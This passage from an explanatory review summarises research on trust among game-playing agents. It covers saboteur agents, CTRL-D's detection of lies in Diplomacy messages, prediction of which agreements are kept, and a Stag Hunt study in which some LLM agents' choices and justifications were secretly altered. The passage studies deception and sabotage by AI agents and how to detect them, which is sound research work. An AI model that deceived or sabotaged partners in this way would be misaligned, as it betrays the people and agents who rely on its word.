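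Trust estimates also changed the proposals. Without estimates, at most 13 per cent of the proposals the researchers examined were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. The share was 19 to 37 per cent with scores alone and 41 to 52 per cent with guidance.

### Judging the offer as well as the player

Past behavior is a good guide to what a saboteur will do next, because its goal is the same in every game, but a poorer guide to what a Diplomacy partner will do, because the partner's interests change as the board position changes. An agent can allow for this by checking each offer for who would gain if the other side broke its word.

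*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a lie detector based on this idea, CTRL-D. A parser first extracts the orders that the sender promises and requests in a message. Cicero's value function then estimates how both players would do if they followed the proposal or departed from it. The method is called counterfactual reinforcement learning because a function trained by reinforcement learning scores moves that nobody has made.

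Suppose Germany asks Austria to attack Warsaw from Galicia and move its other army out of Bohemia, and promises support from Silesia. The program calculates three numbers, shown here with invented values for each player's expected share of the points, in per cent:

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Austria's result if it follows the proposal or keeps to its own plan, with Germany keeping its word | 20 − 14 = 6 |
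| Switch | Austria's result if it follows the proposal and Germany keeps or breaks its word | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Edge | Germany's result from breaking its word if Austria follows the proposal or keeps to its own plan | 25 − 18 = 7 |

The offer is attractive to Austria, a betrayal would hurt Austria, and Germany would profit from one. All three numbers are high when an offer is too good to be true. The Switch value, 12 here, is also the denominator in the first section's formula for when to trust. If Austria's no-deal value is 14, it should accept only if it thinks Germany is more than (14 − 8)/12 = 50 per cent likely to keep its word.

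A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's wording and decides whether the message is a lie. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, who had marked 80 of their own messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, so its precision was 0.95 (19 of 20 flagged messages) and its recall was 0.238 (19 of 80 lies). Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model given the same kind of message with a summary of the board and Cicero's predicted orders, flagged 45.5 per cent of messages. It caught 55 per cent of the lies, but only 9.5 per cent of the messages it flagged were lies, barely more than the 8 per cent in the whole sample.

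A warning from CTRL-D is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a message is honest. Of the 980 messages it didn't flag, 61 (6.2 per cent) were lies, compared with 8 per cent of all messages. Forty-one of the missed lies, such as false excuses and false claims of friendship, contained no proposal that the parser could extract. When people corrected the parser's mistakes in the others, recall rose to 0.30.

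The program's one false alarm shows the limit of reasoning from incentives. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia and kept its promise, even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

Precision fell to 0.727 on a larger set of games that included Cicero, where people judged the flagged messages by comparing them with the sender's orders. The researchers didn't compare CTRL-D with a version that used only the wording, so it is unclear how much the three values contributed. They also didn't test whether its warnings helped players make better decisions.

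### Predicting which agreements will last

An agent also needs to know which honest-sounding agreements will still hold when the orders are revealed. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this as outside observers of 140 online games between people.

Their program first looks for agreements. GPT-4o picks out the places that two players mentioned, and a model from Cicero predicts each unit's orders with and without the conversation. If the conversation made an order much more likely, the players probably agreed on it. On hand-labelled games, 63 per cent of the agreements the program found were real, and it found 48 per cent of all real agreements. For GPT-4o alone, the figures were 26 and 47 per cent.

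In the other games, players carried out 8,344 (76 per cent) of the 11,008 agreed orders the program found. More than a third of the detected agreements may not have been agreements, so this percentage isn't a reliable measure of honesty.

The program then scores each agreement. For each player, it multiplies the agreement's strategic value to that player by the player's estimated chance that the partner will honour it. It then multiplies the two players' results, so an agreement scores well only if both benefit and both have reason to expect the other to comply. To test the score, the researchers ranked each agreement against alternatives with different orders for the same units. Honoured agreements came first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violated ones. Cicero's value estimates alone did not distinguish between the two. On a similar ranking measure, where 1 is the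 top, honoured agreements scored 0.36 and violated ones 0.37.

An agreement's value to the players is thus a poor predictor of whether they will keep it, at least without an estimate of what each intends to do. But the same Cicero model helped both to find the agreements and to predict whether players would honour them, so its errors could affect both steps. It was also trained on games from the same website as the test games, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't report whether the two sets overlapped.

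### When the messages themselves are corrupted

All these methods rely on an accurate record of what players said and did. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tampered with that record in a Stag Hunt. Each agent chooses either hare, which always pays 2, or stag, which pays 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise. The agents choose in turn, after seeing what earlier players have reported. The main version has five players, at least three of whom must choose stag for it to pay. If an agent thinks each of the others will choose stag independently with the same probability, stag pays more on average when that probability is above about 39 per cent.

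The researchers secretly "corrupted" some of the agents. Whenever such an agent chose stag, the software changed its choice to hare, and vice versa, then had the model write a justification for the new choice. The other agents saw only the altered version.

The group succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent in five, but only 12 per cent of the time with four. Most of this drop occurred because the software also carried out the altered choices, not because trust collapsed. If all five agents chose stag and four were corrupted, only one stag choice remained. Judged by the agents' original choices, groups with four corrupted agents would still have succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

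The honest agents cooperated somewhat less as corruption increased, and they were more likely to choose stag when more of the earlier reports were of stag. But they didn't adapt enough to protect themselves. With 80 per cent of agents corrupted, honest agents averaged 1.44 points per turn, when always choosing hare would have earned them 2. Their instructions told them to help the group reach the best outcome, which may have kept them choosing stag.

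The agents showed little sign of judging one another individually. A rule that weighed all visible reports equally matched 82.9 per cent of the honest agents' choices. A rule that gave more weight to players whose reports had agreed with the outcome in earlier rounds matched 85.0 per cent. The games lasted at most four rounds, so the agents had little time to build a record of anyone.

The experiment provides less evidence about misplaced trust than its title suggests. The software carried out the altered choices, so the public reports correctly showed each player's upcoming move, and an agent that believed them was right about the moves. Liu and colleagues note that isolating the effect of misleading messages would require a version in which the software alters the reports but carries out the original choices.
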